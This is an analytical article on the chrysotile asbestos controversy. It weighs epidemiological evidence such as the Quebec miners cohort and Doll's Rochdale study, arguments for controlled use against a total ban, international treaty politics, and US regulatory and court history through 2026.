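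Even if tremolite is to blame, knowing this helps workers only if the chrysotile on sale is free of it. An appendix to Nolan and Schachtman's own submission summarises a 2022 study of two asbestos-cement factories in Zimbabwe. The investigators tested the raw fibre and found amphiboles in four of six samples from Zimbabwean mines and five of six from Russia, including crocidolite in some of the Russian samples.

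### The Quebec miners

The main human evidence comes from the chrysotile mines and mills of Quebec. After a 1964 conference in New York, a working group recommended studying mesothelioma among people exposed to only one type of asbestos. J. Corbett McDonald, an epidemiologist at McGill University, had attended the conference. With support from the mining companies' association, he and his colleagues identified about 11,000 men and 440 women who were born between 1891 and 1920 and had worked in the industry for at least a month.

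Liddell, McDonald and McDonald (1997), in *The 1891-1920 birth cohort of Quebec chrysotile miners and millers*, followed these workers to 1992. Of the 9,780 men they traced, 8,009 had died, including 657 from lung cancer, 38 from mesothelioma and 108 from pneumoconiosis (lung disease caused by dust). They compared these deaths with the number expected at the death rates of Quebec men in general, using the standardised mortality ratio (SMR), which is 1 when the two numbers are equal.

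Liddell and colleagues divided the men at a cumulative exposure of 300 mppcf-years, equal to 60 years at the old American limit of 5 mppcf. Below that line the SMR was 1.07 for all causes of death and 1.21 for lung cancer, and neither rose with exposure. Above it, total deaths and deaths from lung and stomach cancer rose with exposure. They concluded that exposures below the line had been "essentially innocuous", apart from a small risk of pneumoconiosis or mesothelioma. Smoking did far more harm than dust. Men who smoked at least 20 cigarettes a day had 4.6 times the lung cancer SMR of non-smokers.

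Liddell and colleagues equate 300 mppcf-years with roughly 1,000 fibre-years. A person who works for 45 years at the present American limit of 0.1 f/cc accumulates 4.5 fibre-years, less than 0.5% of that exposure.

But the paper calls exposure below the line essentially "innocuous" only in terms of the overall death rate. Dust killed about 70 men below the line, almost half of the cohort's 146 deaths from pneumoconiosis and mesothelioma. Liddell and colleagues calculated that removing these 70 or so deaths would have lowered the SMR for all causes only from 1.07 to 1.06.

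The lung cancer figure is harder to interpret. If dust caused the 21% excess below the line, the excess should have grown with exposure. It did not, which suggests another cause, such as smoking. But errors in the exposure estimates could also have hidden a trend by putting some lightly exposed men in the heavily exposed groups and vice versa. The estimates came from impinger readings. Case, Korchevskiy and Korchevskiy (2025), in *Updates on exposure estimation for the Québec cohort*, found that a single impinger reading accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in fibre counts taken alongside it (on logarithmic scales). The match was much better when they averaged the readings in groups of 30, so estimates for a whole career may be more accurate than the single-reading result suggests.

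Disease also continued to appear late in the men's lives. An earlier paper from the same study, *The 1891-1920 birth cohort of Quebec chrysotile miners and millers* (1993), reports that the SMR for lung cancer rose from 1.25 in 1951–75 to 1.39 in 1976–88, while mesothelioma deaths rose from 8 to 25.

### A threshold for mesothelioma?

Case and colleagues used the same men to estimate a dose below which chrysotile does not cause mesothelioma. They excluded cases with probable exposure to amphiboles, including five men from a small factory that had used crocidolite. Among the remaining 30 cases, the lowest exposure was between 18 and 50 fibre-years, depending on how they converted the old dust readings. They call this a "practical threshold", and it is at least four times what a worker accumulates in 45 years at the American limit.

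They also fitted an equation to the death rates of four groups of men:

mesothelioma rate = 0.0041 × log₁₀(exposure) − 0.0039

The rate reaches zero at 8.9 mppcf-years (million particles per cubic foot, multiplied by years of exposure), which Case and colleagues offer as support for a threshold. But any rising line drawn against the logarithm of exposure must reach zero at some exposure above zero, because the logarithm falls without limit as exposure approaches zero. The equation would therefore have produced a threshold whether or not one exists. They acknowledge that this method can estimate where a threshold would be but cannot prove that one exists.

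The lowest exposure among the cases is weak evidence for a similar reason. Mesothelioma was rare in this cohort and killed about one in 1,100 of the 4,433 men in the least exposed group. At rates that low, a group of a few thousand people may easily have no cases below a given dose even if doses that low carry a risk.

### Other chrysotile workers

The risk to miners may also differ from the risk to people who process the fibre. The appendix to Nolan and Schachtman's submission summarises a 1997 study by Green and colleagues of textile workers in Charleston, South Carolina, whose mill used chrysotile from Quebec and elsewhere. At the same estimated exposure, these workers had about 50 times the miners' risk of lung cancer. Green and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that the textile workers breathed unusually long fibres. If so, the risk depends on what a factory does with chrysotile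 as well as on how much of it is in the air.

The largest group of chrysotile workers studied is in Russia. *Occupational cohort study of current and former workers exposed to chrysotile* describes 35,837 people who worked in the mine and factories of the town of Asbest. By 2015, 12,729 of them had died, only 10 from mesothelioma. This fits the defenders' view that chrysotile seldom causes mesothelioma, although the average follow-up for men was only 21.7 years, about half the disease's usual latency. But *Cause-specific mortality among workers in asbestos mining and enrichment factories* (2025) compares the same workers with the surrounding region and finds raised lung cancer mortality among the men in the upper half of dust exposure. *Prevention of Asbestos-Related Disease in Countries Currently Using Asbestos* (2016) cites Chinese studies that found excess lung cancer and mesothelioma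 among chrysotile miners and textile workers.

### Cement, substitutes and cheap pipes

Most chrysotile now goes into cement sheets and pipes. A 2026 letter defending chrysotile in Malaysiakini, a Malaysian news site, stated that the cement makes it "impossible" for enough fibre to escape to cause disease. This is plausible for an intact roof sheet, but people also cut, drill and break cement. Perry, Kissell and Paustenbach cut old asbestos-cement pipe with a powered saw in a 2026 experiment summarised in Nolan and Schachtman's appendix. Half-hour samples averaged about 0.8 f/cc above ground and 10.6 f/cc in a trench. The trench average was over 100 times the American eight-hour limit.

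Perry and colleagues nevertheless judged the risk to be low. They assumed that a pipe layer would use such a saw for eight minutes a day, one day a week. Over a 45-year career, this gave at most about 1 fibre-year of chrysotile, far below the doses at which the studies they relied on had found an effect. Their conclusion depends on how often people cut pipe this way. The pipe also contained 10–15% crocidolite. Tweedale and McCulloch write that manufacturers used to add it because cement products made with chrysotile alone warped if workers handled them before they set.

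Defenders also question whether the alternatives are any safer. Nolan and Schachtman compare asbestos substitutes to margarine, which people chose over butter for their health, although some kinds turned out to be worse. They want the EPA to assess the substitutes before it restricts chrysotile any further. WHO found a high cancer hazard in some of the replacement fibres it assessed, so the objection has some force. However, it found that many others posed a relatively low hazard and that ordinary building materials without fibres could do some of the same jobs. Substitutes therefore need to be chosen carefully, but the risk from some of them does not by itself justify keeping chrysotile.

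The last step in the argument is economic. In a 2010 interview with ICIJ, McDonald said that rebuilding Haiti without asbestos after its earthquake would "cost them much more", and he thought any health effects of chrysotile would be "trivial, if any". In *The Asbestos War*, Kazan-Allen, who campaigns for a ban, quotes an industry text in which the expense of asbestos-free pipes is said to have forced planners to cut water systems by half, and readers are asked how many people have fallen fatally ill as a result. This is the strongest moral argument for controlled use, since unsafe water can kill a child within days. But the quoted text gives no number for these deaths, so they cannot be compared with deaths from asbestos. The argument also assumes that the workers who make and cut the pipes will have protection.

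*Prevention of Asbestos Exposure in Latin America* (2019) replies that the number of cancers depends on how many people are exposed as well as the fibre's potency. Latin America was using over 200,000 tonnes of chrysotile a year, and most workers who handled it had no protection.

### One limit for six minerals

In their 2026 submission, Nolan and Schachtman argue that a single limit for all types of asbestos is too strict for some and too lax for others. In 2007 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US research agency for workplace safety, told the Senate that 45 years at 0.1 f/cc would cause 3.4 cancers per 1,000 workers. The estimate came from a 1986 model that averages the risks of chrysotile, amosite and crocidolite, so it overstates the danger of the least harmful fibre and understates that of the most harmful. Schachtman says the American limit "grossly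 overprotects against chrysotile, and grossly underprotects against crocidolite".

They calculate that the same exposure to chrysotile would cause 0.067 cancers per 1,000 workers, using separate estimates for each fibre by the British government epidemiologists Hodgson and Darnton. This is about a fiftieth of the NIOSH figure and well below the target of 1 per 1,000 that NIOSH had given the Senate.

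The point about averaging is sound, and some authorities have acted on it. ACGIH set separate values for different fiber types in 1980, and since 1990 Quebec has allowed 1 f/cc for chrysotile and 0.2 f/cc for amosite and crocidolite. The figure of 0.067 is less certain.

The estimate of 0.067 per 1,000 assumes that the workers do not smoke. Nolan and Schachtman say that lung cancer accounts for 0.022 of this figure and that smokers have at least ten times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Since asbestos multiplies that risk, the lung cancer figure for smokers would be at least 0.22 and the total about 0.27, which is four times the published estimate but still below 1 per 1,000.

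They also reject predictions based on workers exposed before 1971, arguing that conditions have changed too much since then. But Hodgson and Darnton's estimates come from such workers too. Nolan and Schachtman say they know of no study of people exposed only after 1994, when the present American limit took effect. So nobody has directly observed how many people fall ill after a career at 0.1 f/cc, and both 3.4 and 0.067 are extrapolations from much dustier workplaces.

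Their direct evidence on mesothelioma is selective. They count three mesothelioma deaths among 2,002 deaths in three American groups of chrysotile workers, or 0.15%, compared with 0.17% for American men in general. Those men include former insulators and shipyard workers, whose exposure to amphiboles raises the average. The count also cannot include a group of North Carolina textile workers, for whom Case and colleagues list eight mesotheliomas and about 1,275 expected deaths from all causes, a ratio of roughly 0.6%.

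Separate limits would also be hard to apply to old buildings. De Guire and colleagues report that 69% of the samples of sprayed asbestos from Montreal's schools contained only chrysotile, 29% contained a mixture of chrysotile and amphiboles, and 2% contained only amphiboles. A renovation crew would not know which limit applied until someone tested the material. Schachtman replies that many ordinary laboratories can now tell the fibres apart. If he is right, the stronger half of his argument is for a tighter limit where amphiboles are present, because people still have to remove them even though nobody sells them any more.

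### The organisations behind the doctrine

Canada did more than any other country to promote controlled use. In 1984 Quebec's mine owners and the Canadian and Quebec governments founded the Asbestos Institute in Montreal, later renamed the Chrysotile Institute. According to Kazan-Allen, it had received $54 million by 2001, a third from each of the three founders. In 1999–2000 it led 16 missions to 12 countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia to hold workshops on safe use. It also asked buyers of Canadian fibre to sign a voluntary agreement on safe handling and helped found national industry associations in about a dozen countries. Luis Cejudo Alva, who ran the Mexican association, told ICIJ that in the 1990s its members agreed with Canadian and American companies to stop selling asbestos to factories without adequate safety measures, and that some factories closed as a result. In 2002 Quebec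 adopted a policy of "increased and safe use", which aimed to raise demand for chrysotile products.

In 1986 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, gave the doctrine an international legal text by adopting Convention 162 on safety in the use of asbestos. A country that ratifies it must set exposure limits and revise them as knowledge and technology advance. Employers must bring exposure as far below the limit as is reasonably practicable, measure the dust, keep records and offer medical examinations. The convention prohibits crocidolite and the spraying of any asbestos, with some exceptions. It also requires governments to replace asbestos, or to ban it wholly or partly, where this is necessary to protect workers and technically practicable.

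Supporters of controlled use could cite the exposure limits in the ILO's asbestos convention, and opponents could cite its rule on replacing asbestos. According to the 2025 *Conference Statement* of ITUC-Asia Pacific, a regional trade union body, a resolution at the ILO's annual conference in June 2006 confirmed that the convention does not justify the continued use of asbestos, including chrysotile.

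Canada banned asbestos in 2018, and the International Chrysotile Association now leads the campaign for controlled use. Baur and Frank describe it as the successor to the Asbestos International Association, and say that mining companies in Russia, Kazakhstan and Zimbabwe finance it together with industrialists in India and Mexico. In 2026 the association opposed Malaysia's plans to phase out chrysotile. BWI (2026), the international federation of building workers' unions, accused the association of promoting a "deadly myth". The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment, still permits cement products containing up to 20% asbestos, according to BWI (2025), although several other development banks have banned asbestos altogether.

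### Who still mines and uses chrysotile

Mines in 22 countries produced 4.8 million tonnes of asbestos in 1980, according to *History before It Happens*, published by the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat (IBAS), a campaign group. The US Geological Survey (2026) puts output in 2025 at 960,000 tonnes, nearly all from four countries, and world consumption at 930,000 tonnes, down from about 2 million in 2000. The table's figures for asbestos use are for 2023 and were calculated by the environmental consultant Barry Castleman for IBAS's *Global Asbestos Snapshot August 2025* (2025).

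| Country | Mined in 2025 (tonnes) | Used in 2023 (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | 310,000 | 109,000 |
| China | 250,000 | 284,000 |
| Kazakhstan | 250,000 | 15,000 |
| Brazil | 150,000 | not listed |
| India | none | 482,000 |
| Uzbekistan | none | 125,000 |
| Indonesia | none | 94,400 |

The Russian figure may be too low. The Survey's previous edition put Russian output at 600,000 tonnes in both 2023 and 2024, but the new edition cut the 2024 figure to about 307,000. IBAS's *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain* (2026) quotes later information that Russian mines are producing at typical levels. If Russia mined 600,000 tonnes in 2025, the world total was about 1.25 million.

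India is the largest market for asbestos, although it banned mining it more than a decade ago. It imported nearly 2 million tonnes between 2020 and 2025, much of it for cement building products, according to Kazan-Allen's *The Death Throes of the Asbestos Industry*. Uzbekistan uses the most per person, at 3.4 kilograms a year compared with 0.3 in India.

Brazil's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that mining, selling and using asbestos were unconstitutional, and upheld the ruling in 2023, but the country's only mine continues to export. A 2024 law in the state of Goiás gives the mine five years to stop, starting when the company and the state agree on a closure plan, which they had not done by the end of September 2025. The United States used about 50 tonnes of asbestos in 2025, all from stockpiles and all in chlorine plants. The EPA requires those plants to stop using asbestos by 2036 at the latest.

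## The case for banning all asbestos

Advocates of a ban argue that chrysotile causes cancer, that nobody has found a safe dose, that many of the people who breathe it work or live outside any monitored factory, and that builders can use other materials. If all of this is true, continued use would kill people for the sake of a replaceable product, though fewer than crocidolite or amosite would have killed. Advocates therefore do not have to show that chrysotile is as dangerous as those amphiboles.

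### What the health bodies hold

In its monograph on asbestos, IARC finds "sufficient evidence in humans for the carcinogenicity of all forms of asbestos". It concludes that asbestos causes mesothelioma and cancers of the lung, larynx and ovary. It also reports associations with cancers of the pharynx, stomach and colorectum, although its experts split evenly on whether the colorectal evidence was sufficient.

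On this basis IARC puts every type of asbestos in Group 1, its top category. The category reflects how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer, not how much cancer it causes. Group 1 also includes alcoholic drinks and wood dust, which most governments regulate without prohibiting, so the classification cannot justify a ban by itself. WHO's *Chrysotile Asbestos* (2014), a booklet for governments, explains that asbestos deserves different treatment because it is a single identifiable cause of cancer, people can prevent exposure to it, and it causes more disease than many other Group 1 agents.

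WHO advises countries "to stop the use of all forms of asbestos" and to use low-hazard materials instead. The Collegium Ramazzini (2015) says the responsible course is "to ban all extraction and use of asbestos, including chrysotile". It then had 180 members in 35 countries and had called for a global ban since 1993.

WHO's booklet says "Absolutely not" to the question of whether future research could change its view that chrysotile causes cancer. IARC's *About Asbestos*, which introduces the agency's study of the Russian chrysotile workers, says scientists still need to learn, among other things, how the risks of lung cancer and mesothelioma vary with the length and intensity of exposure to chrysotile. This is compatible with WHO's position, because it concerns the size of the risk rather than whether chrysotile causes cancer. But defenders of controlled use mostly dispute the size of the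 risk, and IARC agrees that it needs to be known more precisely.

### From "no safe level" to a ban

WHO bases its advice on the lack of evidence for a threshold below which asbestos does not cause cancer, and on studies that found raised cancer risks in populations exposed to very low levels. Failing to find a threshold does not prove that none exists, but advocates of a ban argue that anyone who wants to expose people should have to show that the exposure is harmless.

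If risk rises in proportion to dose from zero, the expected number of deaths depends on the total dose across everyone exposed. Ten thousand people with 1 fibre-year each would suffer as many extra cancers as 1,000 people with 10 fibre-years each. Rotating workers through a dusty job, as the wartime shipyards did, would lower each person's risk but not reduce the number of deaths. An exposure limit also does not restrict how many people are exposed. According to WHO, India's use of asbestos rose from 145,000 tonnes in 2000 to 462,000 in 2010. To keep the total dose from growing, the exposure caused by each tonne would have had to fall by more than two-thirds.

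Some advocates move too quickly from this premise to a ban. The Australian government's Asbestos Safety and Eradication Agency argues in its *Chrysotile Asbestos Fact Sheet* that controlled use is not feasible because no level is known to be safe. The same reasoning would rule out medical X-rays, since ionising radiation is also in Group 1 and regulators generally assume that it has no safe dose. NIOSH made a more careful claim in 1976. It recommended a limit of 0.1 f/cc, the lowest level that ordinary microscopy could reliably measure, and added that "only a ban can assure protections against carcinogenic effects of asbestos", as Lemen and Landrigan report. This means only that a limit leaves some risk. Whether people should accept that risk depends on what they gain from asbestos and whether another material would do the same job.

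### People outside the factory

About 90% of chrysotile goes into cement building materials, according to WHO's booklet. The highest exposures come from repackaging asbestos, mixing it with other materials and dry-cutting finished products with abrasive tools. WHO says policymakers are now less concerned about mines and factories than about construction, where the workforce is large, fragmented and often informal.

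Exposure continues after construction, during repairs and demolition and when storms and earthquakes break roofs apart. People in informal settlements may also salvage waste to build with if nobody disposes of it properly. A factory can enclose its mixing machines, but it can't control someone who breaks one of its roof sheets 40 years later. WHO makes this argument in response to the claim that modern cement locks the fibres in, while accepting that the cement may contain them when it is made.

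WHO counts at least 376 cases of mesothelioma among the wives and children of asbestos workers. Recorded cases outside work are few compared with the 107,000 deaths a year that WHO then attributed to exposure at work, so this part of the case rests mainly on construction workers. Exposure limits formally apply to them, but to enforce the limits, inspectors would have to find them on thousands of small sites.

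This argument is weaker if a threshold exists. If chrysotile were harmless below 18 fibre-years, the lowest estimate by Case and colleagues, a householder who occasionally drilled a roof sheet would be in no danger. Only people who regularly cut the material without protection could still be in danger.

Governments that use chrysotile sometimes say they have seen few cases of mesothelioma. WHO replies that a country without a disease register will not find the cases, and that the disease can take decades to appear after exposure. It also estimates that asbestos causes about six lung cancers for every mesothelioma, and doctors can easily attribute those cancers to smoking.

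A ban does not remove asbestos already in buildings. *Asbestos in High-Risk Communities* makes this point about contaminated towns and places where asbestos occurs naturally. Countries with bans therefore still depend on dust limits, masks and wet methods to protect removal crews. A defender of controlled use could ask why the same precautions would not protect the people who install new asbestos sheets. Advocates of a ban can reply that removal is unavoidable, while every new sheet adds to the amount that someone must later remove.

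### National bans

Iceland banned all types of asbestos in 1983 and Norway followed in 1984, both with exceptions, according to the chronology in *A Worn-Out Welcome*. Over the next decade Denmark, Switzerland, Austria, Italy, Finland and Germany banned chrysotile, also with exceptions, some of which lasted until 2011 in Germany. Other governments banned the amphiboles first. Japan banned crocidolite and amosite in 1995 but did not ban all use until 2012, according to WHO.

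France banned chrysotile in 1996. Canada, a major exporter, challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization, which upheld it in 2001. In 1999 Britain banned chrysotile, and a European Union directive required every member state to do so by 2005, with an exception for diaphragms in existing chlorine plants.

In several countries, asbestos use had collapsed before the full ban took effect. Britain used 143,000 tonnes in 1976 and 10,000 in 1995. Japan's use fell from about 320,000 tonnes in 1988 to under 5,000 in 2005. These countries went on building roofs and laying pipes, which is good evidence that industries can replace asbestos. Most of the fall had causes other than the full bans, including tighter rules, lawsuits and public alarm.

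Canada changed its position on asbestos only after its mines stopped production in 2011. In 2012 the government of Quebec lent $58 million to reopen one of them, but the Parti Québécois won the provincial election that September and promised to cancel the loan. Within days the federal government said it would stop opposing international controls on chrysotile. It announced a national asbestos ban in 2016, which took effect at the end of 2018. Evidence that chrysotile causes cancer had been available for decades, so the closure of the mines more likely explains the change.

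### The Rotterdam Convention

The Rotterdam Convention is a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, in force since 2004. When a chemical is listed, importing countries receive information about the hazard and decide whether to accept shipments, and exporters must respect their decision. Listing does not ban the chemical. These modest requirements seem to suit controlled use, since a buyer needs to know about a hazard to control it.

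Before the treaty's members consider a chemical, a scientific committee must receive notices of regulatory action from at least two regions and check them against the treaty's criteria. The members agreed in 2006 that chrysotile met the criteria, but listing requires consensus, so any one of them can prevent it. In 2011 Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam objected (Insurance Journal, 2011). After Canada dropped its opposition, The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos* named seven countries accused of blocking the listing: Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Zimbabwe, India and Vietnam. When the 2017 meeting also failed to list chrysotile, the physician Arthur Frank told Chemistry World that it was "the tyranny of the minority".

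Supporters of listing then tried to change the rules. In 2023 they proposed a new annex for chemicals that had met the criteria but failed to win consensus. The annex would have bound only the countries that ratified it. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), the proposal narrowly missed the three-fourths majority it needed. In 2025 Kazakhstan, one of the largest producers of chrysotile, proposed letting the members close any agenda item left unresolved after three ordinary meetings. This could have taken chrysotile off the agenda, but Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal.

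At the most recent meeting, on 7 May 2025, many members supported listing chrysotile and six opposed it, so the members postponed the question again. They plan to meet next in Panama City, tentatively from 19 to 30 April 2027 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

### The American ban of 1989

In the 1970s US agencies banned particular uses of asbestos, starting with sprayed fireproofing and insulation in 1973. In 1989 the EPA issued a rule under the Toxic Substances Control Act to phase out most asbestos products. Companies sued, and on 18 October 1991 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

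The judges did not dispute that asbestos causes cancer, but they objected to how the EPA had justified a ban. The Act at that time required the agency to control an unreasonable risk by the "least burdensome" means that gave adequate protection, and its options ranged from warning labels to prohibition. The EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing, without working out what the intermediate measures would achieve. The court also found some of the costs out of proportion to the benefits. By the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save three lives over 13 years at a cost of $128–227 million, or at least $43 million per life. The EPA had counted only lives saved in those 13 years, and the court would not let it use unquantified later benefits to justify the cost.

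The court's other main objection was that the EPA had not properly assessed whether substitutes for asbestos were themselves dangerous. Plastic pipe, for example, is made from vinyl chloride, a known carcinogen, and brakes without asbestos might stop cars less well. The court held that without comparing these risks with those of asbestos, the agency could not show that its ban would make people safer.

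Cement pipe and sheet, floor tiles, brake linings and many other products stayed legal. The ban survived for flooring felt, a few kinds of paper and any new use. Lemen and Landrigan blame the asbestos industry's power for the lack of an American ban. Judging by the ruling, another obstacle was a statute that made any ban very hard to justify.

### Are the substitutes any safer?

The court was right that replacing one hazard with another can leave people worse off, and Nolan and Schachtman still make this objection. It has to be tested separately for each use, because the alternatives differ. Sheet metal, which sheds no fibres, can replace asbestos-cement roofing in some uses. Manufacturers can also reinforce cement with cellulose or polyvinyl alcohol fibres, nearly all of which are more than 10 micrometres thick, too thick to reach the alveoli.

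Vinyl chloride, which is used to make plastic pipe, is a much better candidate for controlled use than asbestos. It is a danger mainly in the chemical plants that make and process it, which are few enough for inspectors to monitor. Asbestos leaves the factory inside asbestos-cement pipe and exposes whoever cuts the pipe, in any trench, for as long as it stays in the ground.

Defenders of chrysotile have a stronger point about substitute fibres that have been little studied. Cancers from a newer fibre might also take decades to appear, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that it is safe, as it once was for asbestos. WHO found that some substitute fibres are highly hazardous, but that is a reason to avoid those fibres, and most of the alternatives remain available. *The Case for a Global Ban on Asbestos* (2010) concludes that there is "no medical or scientific basis to exempt chrysotile"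 from a worldwide ban. That is too sweeping if it means that chrysotile is as potent as other types of asbestos, but lower potency alone would not justify an exemption when safer materials can do the same work.

### The 2024 rule and the 2026 ruling

In 2016 Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act, removing the "least burdensome" requirement and telling the EPA to ignore cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. In March 2024 the agency banned the remaining American uses of chrysotile that it had identified, including diaphragms in chlorine plants, sheet gaskets, oilfield brake blocks and replacement car brakes, with deadlines ranging from months to years. Asbestos already had few uses left in the United States, which accounted for about 0.005% of world consumption in 2025. The rule does not cover other types of asbestos or the asbestos already in buildings.

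Chemical industry associations sued, arguing that the ban went too far. The United Steelworkers also sued, seeking interim protection for more chemical workers, as did a group of health organisations, firefighters' unions and scientists who wanted the ban to cover more fibres and uses. That group included the Collegium Ramazzini, Lemen and Landrigan. In 2025 the EPA considered revising the rule but abandoned the idea in July.

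Challenges to the rule went to the Fifth Circuit, which had struck down the 1989 ban. On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed them all because no challenger had shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that the rule caused and that a court could remedy. The judges had raised the issue themselves a few days before the hearing. According to Judge Engelhardt's opinion in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the industry associations had written almost nothing about standing and had not identified the members that the rule harmed. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) describes the other failures. The Steelworkers referred to thousands of exposed gasket workers without naming one. A firefighters' union cited data showing that firefighters have twice the usual rate of mesothelioma, but the court called its claim of increased risk conjecture.

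The 2024 ban therefore remains in force, and no court has ruled on whether the EPA justified it properly. Another panel of the same court struck down a similar EPA rule on its merits earlier in 2026. Engelhardt mentions that decision in a footnote to his opinion but declines to discuss what it means for future cases.

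## How the cancer evidence met an unchanged limit, 1935 to 1970

ACGIH chose a limit of 5 mppcf in 1946 to prevent asbestosis. Over the next two decades, doctors and epidemiologists published steadily better evidence that asbestos also causes cancer, but ACGIH kept publishing the same limit. Historians disagree about when it should have stopped, partly because they disagree about what each study could show when it appeared, and partly because they disagree about the burden of proof. Someone who thinks a limit should stand until evidence proves it unsafe will pick a later date than someone who thinks a limit needs good evidence from the start.

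### One weaver, then 235 deaths

Lynch and Smith (1935), in *Pulmonary Asbestosis III*, reported the first known case of lung cancer in an asbestos worker, a 57-year-old man who had woven cotton for about 22 years and asbestos for about 21. At autopsy, his lungs were heavily scarred, and the base of the right lung had a cavity that looked tuberculous. Under the microscope, it proved to be a cancer growing from one of the airways.

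Lynch and Smith did not conclude that asbestos had caused the tumour. They thought that the scarring had come first and that chronic irritation of the airway could plausibly have led to the tumour. They did not record whether the man smoked. One patient may have two diseases by coincidence, so the report could only raise a suspicion. Richard Doll, the British epidemiologist who helped to establish that smoking causes lung cancer, recalled in his lecture on occupational cancer, *Pott and the prospects for prevention* (1975), that few people paid the report much attention.

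German doctors were quicker to link asbestos to lung cancer. According to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a review of the medical literature, three German papers and an Austrian review reported a link in 1938. Two of the German researchers, Nordmann and Sorge, estimated that about 12% of asbestosis patients might develop lung cancer, and they produced lung tumours in mice by having them inhale chrysotile. By 1939, Castleman and Ziem write, German state insurers were compensating workers who had lung cancer together with even slight asbestosis. The government made this a formal rule in 1943. The payments show that German officials found the link convincing enough to spend money on it seven years before ACGIH adopted its limit, but not that the question was settled, since insurers can pay without scientific proof.

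The next evidence came from the British factory inspectorate's file of people who had died of asbestosis or whose autopsies had revealed it. In 1949 Merewether, who had led the survey of 1930, reported that 31 of the 235 people in the file (13.2%) had cancer of the lung or pleura, the lining of the chest, compared with lung cancer in 91 of 6,884 people (1.3%) with silicosis, the scarring caused by silica dust. Scarring alone therefore did not seem to explain the cancers. By 1955 the asbestosis file had grown to 365 deaths, 65 of them with cancer. About a quarter of the people added since Merewether's count had it.

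These percentages depend heavily on whose bodies doctors examined. In his own autopsies, published in 1951, the pathologist Gloyne found lung cancer in 14.1% of people with asbestosis and 6.9% of those with silicosis. The asbestosis figure hardly differs from Merewether's, but the silicosis figure is five times higher, so the excess shrinks from tenfold to twofold. The British figures were strong grounds for suspicion, but no one could use them to work out a worker's chance of getting lung cancer, because the file contained only people who had asbestosis and had died.

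### The Rochdale factory

To measure a worker's risk, Doll studied a defined group of men, whether or not they had fallen ill, at Turner & Newall's large asbestos textile factory in Rochdale, in northern England. *The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology* (Tweedale, 2007) recounts that the company asked for the research in 1953 and that Doll published it in 1955 against the company's wishes.

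Doll followed 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years in the parts of the factory where they were liable to breathe asbestos. At national death rates, 15.4 of them would have died during the study, but 39 did. Lung cancer killed 11, when 0.8 such deaths were expected. Doll described the risk as ten times normal, though the ratio of the raw figures is nearly fourteen. At the normal risk, the probability of 11 or more lung cancer deaths would have been about one in a billion, so chance could not explain the result even in so small a group.

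The paper also suggested that the dust controls that followed the 1931 regulations had removed the danger for men who started work later. Doll could not yet have known this, because lung cancer usually takes 20 to 30 years to appear and a man hired in 1933 completed his twentieth year only in 1953. An update in 1965 said that the special dangers of the work had possibly been "completely eliminated", but that nobody could yet be confident of this. Only 198 men had by then worked there for 20 years or more. According to Tweedale, the New York physician Irving Selikoff thought that Doll should have followed the men for at least 30 years. Selikoff's view gained support when Doll and the statistician Julian Peto later found an excess of lung cancer among men exposed after 1933.

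The 1955 paper established that long work in asbestos dust could cause a fatal disease that the American limit of 5 mppcf had not been designed to prevent. It also suggested that cleaner air would deal with the disease. But the British regulations specified ventilation and set no numerical limit, so even a real improvement at Rochdale would not have shown that 5 mppcf was safe.

### Tumours in people who had never worked with asbestos

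The link between asbestos and mesothelioma emerged at a hospital in Kimberley, South Africa. Doll describes how a physician there, C. A. Sleggs, noticed that some patients with fluid around the lungs did not respond to tuberculosis drugs, and that all of them came from the same direction. He sent them to Johannesburg, where biopsies found 16 mesotheliomas. The pathologist J. C. Wagner remembered seeing asbestos in the lungs of an earlier patient and suggested it as the cause. This seemed unlikely because the patients included a housewife, a cattle herder, an insurance agent and an accountant.

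Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand published 33 cases of mesothelioma in 1960. According to Lieben and Pistawka's (1967) summary, all but one of the patients had probably been exposed to crocidolite, the blue asbestos mined in the region. The paper prompted studies elsewhere, including Newhouse and Thompson's *Epidemiology of Mesothelial Tumors in the London Area* (1965).

A workplace limit could not protect an accountant whose exposure came from living near a mine. The cases also suggested that mesothelioma could develop after much less exposure than asbestosis does, although nobody had measured the dust the patients had breathed. Because the mineral was crocidolite, a reader in 1960 could reasonably wonder whether the finding applied to chrysotile, which most factories used.

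### The New York insulators

In April 1964, Selikoff, Churg and Hammond published *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia*, a study of men who installed insulation in buildings and ships. They took their data from the membership records of two union branches in New York and Newark, whereas Doll had depended on a company for his. The union records were unusually complete because few men left the trade.

Selikoff and colleagues took all 632 men on the union's books at the end of 1942 and traced what happened to them over the next 20 years. Earlier work had suggested that asbestos cancers seldom appeared within 20 years of first exposure, so the researchers counted each man's years only after that point. The 339 men who had started before 1924 counted from the beginning of the study, and the other 293 joined the count as each reached the 20-year mark. The researchers then multiplied the resulting 8,737.5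 person-years by the death rates of white American men of the same ages in the same periods.

| Period | Deaths, all causes | Expected | Deaths from cancer of the lung or pleura | Expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1943–47 | 28 | 39.7 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 1948–52 | 54 | 50.8 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 1953–57 | 85 | 56.6 | 13 | 2.0 |
| 1958–62 | 88 | 54.4 | 18 | 2.4 |

Cancer of the lung or pleura killed 45 men, 6.8 times the 6.6 expected. Four men had mesothelioma, three in the chest and one in the abdomen. Cancers of the stomach, colon and rectum killed 29, against 9.4 expected, and other cancers were no more common than usual. Asbestosis itself killed only 12, on average 45.8 years after they had started work.

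In the first five years the insulators died less often than other men. Everyone on the list had been fit enough to work in 1942, and people too ill to work have very high death rates, so a group of active workers tends to look healthy at first. Someone who followed these men only until 1947 and looked at total deaths would have concluded that insulation work was harmless.

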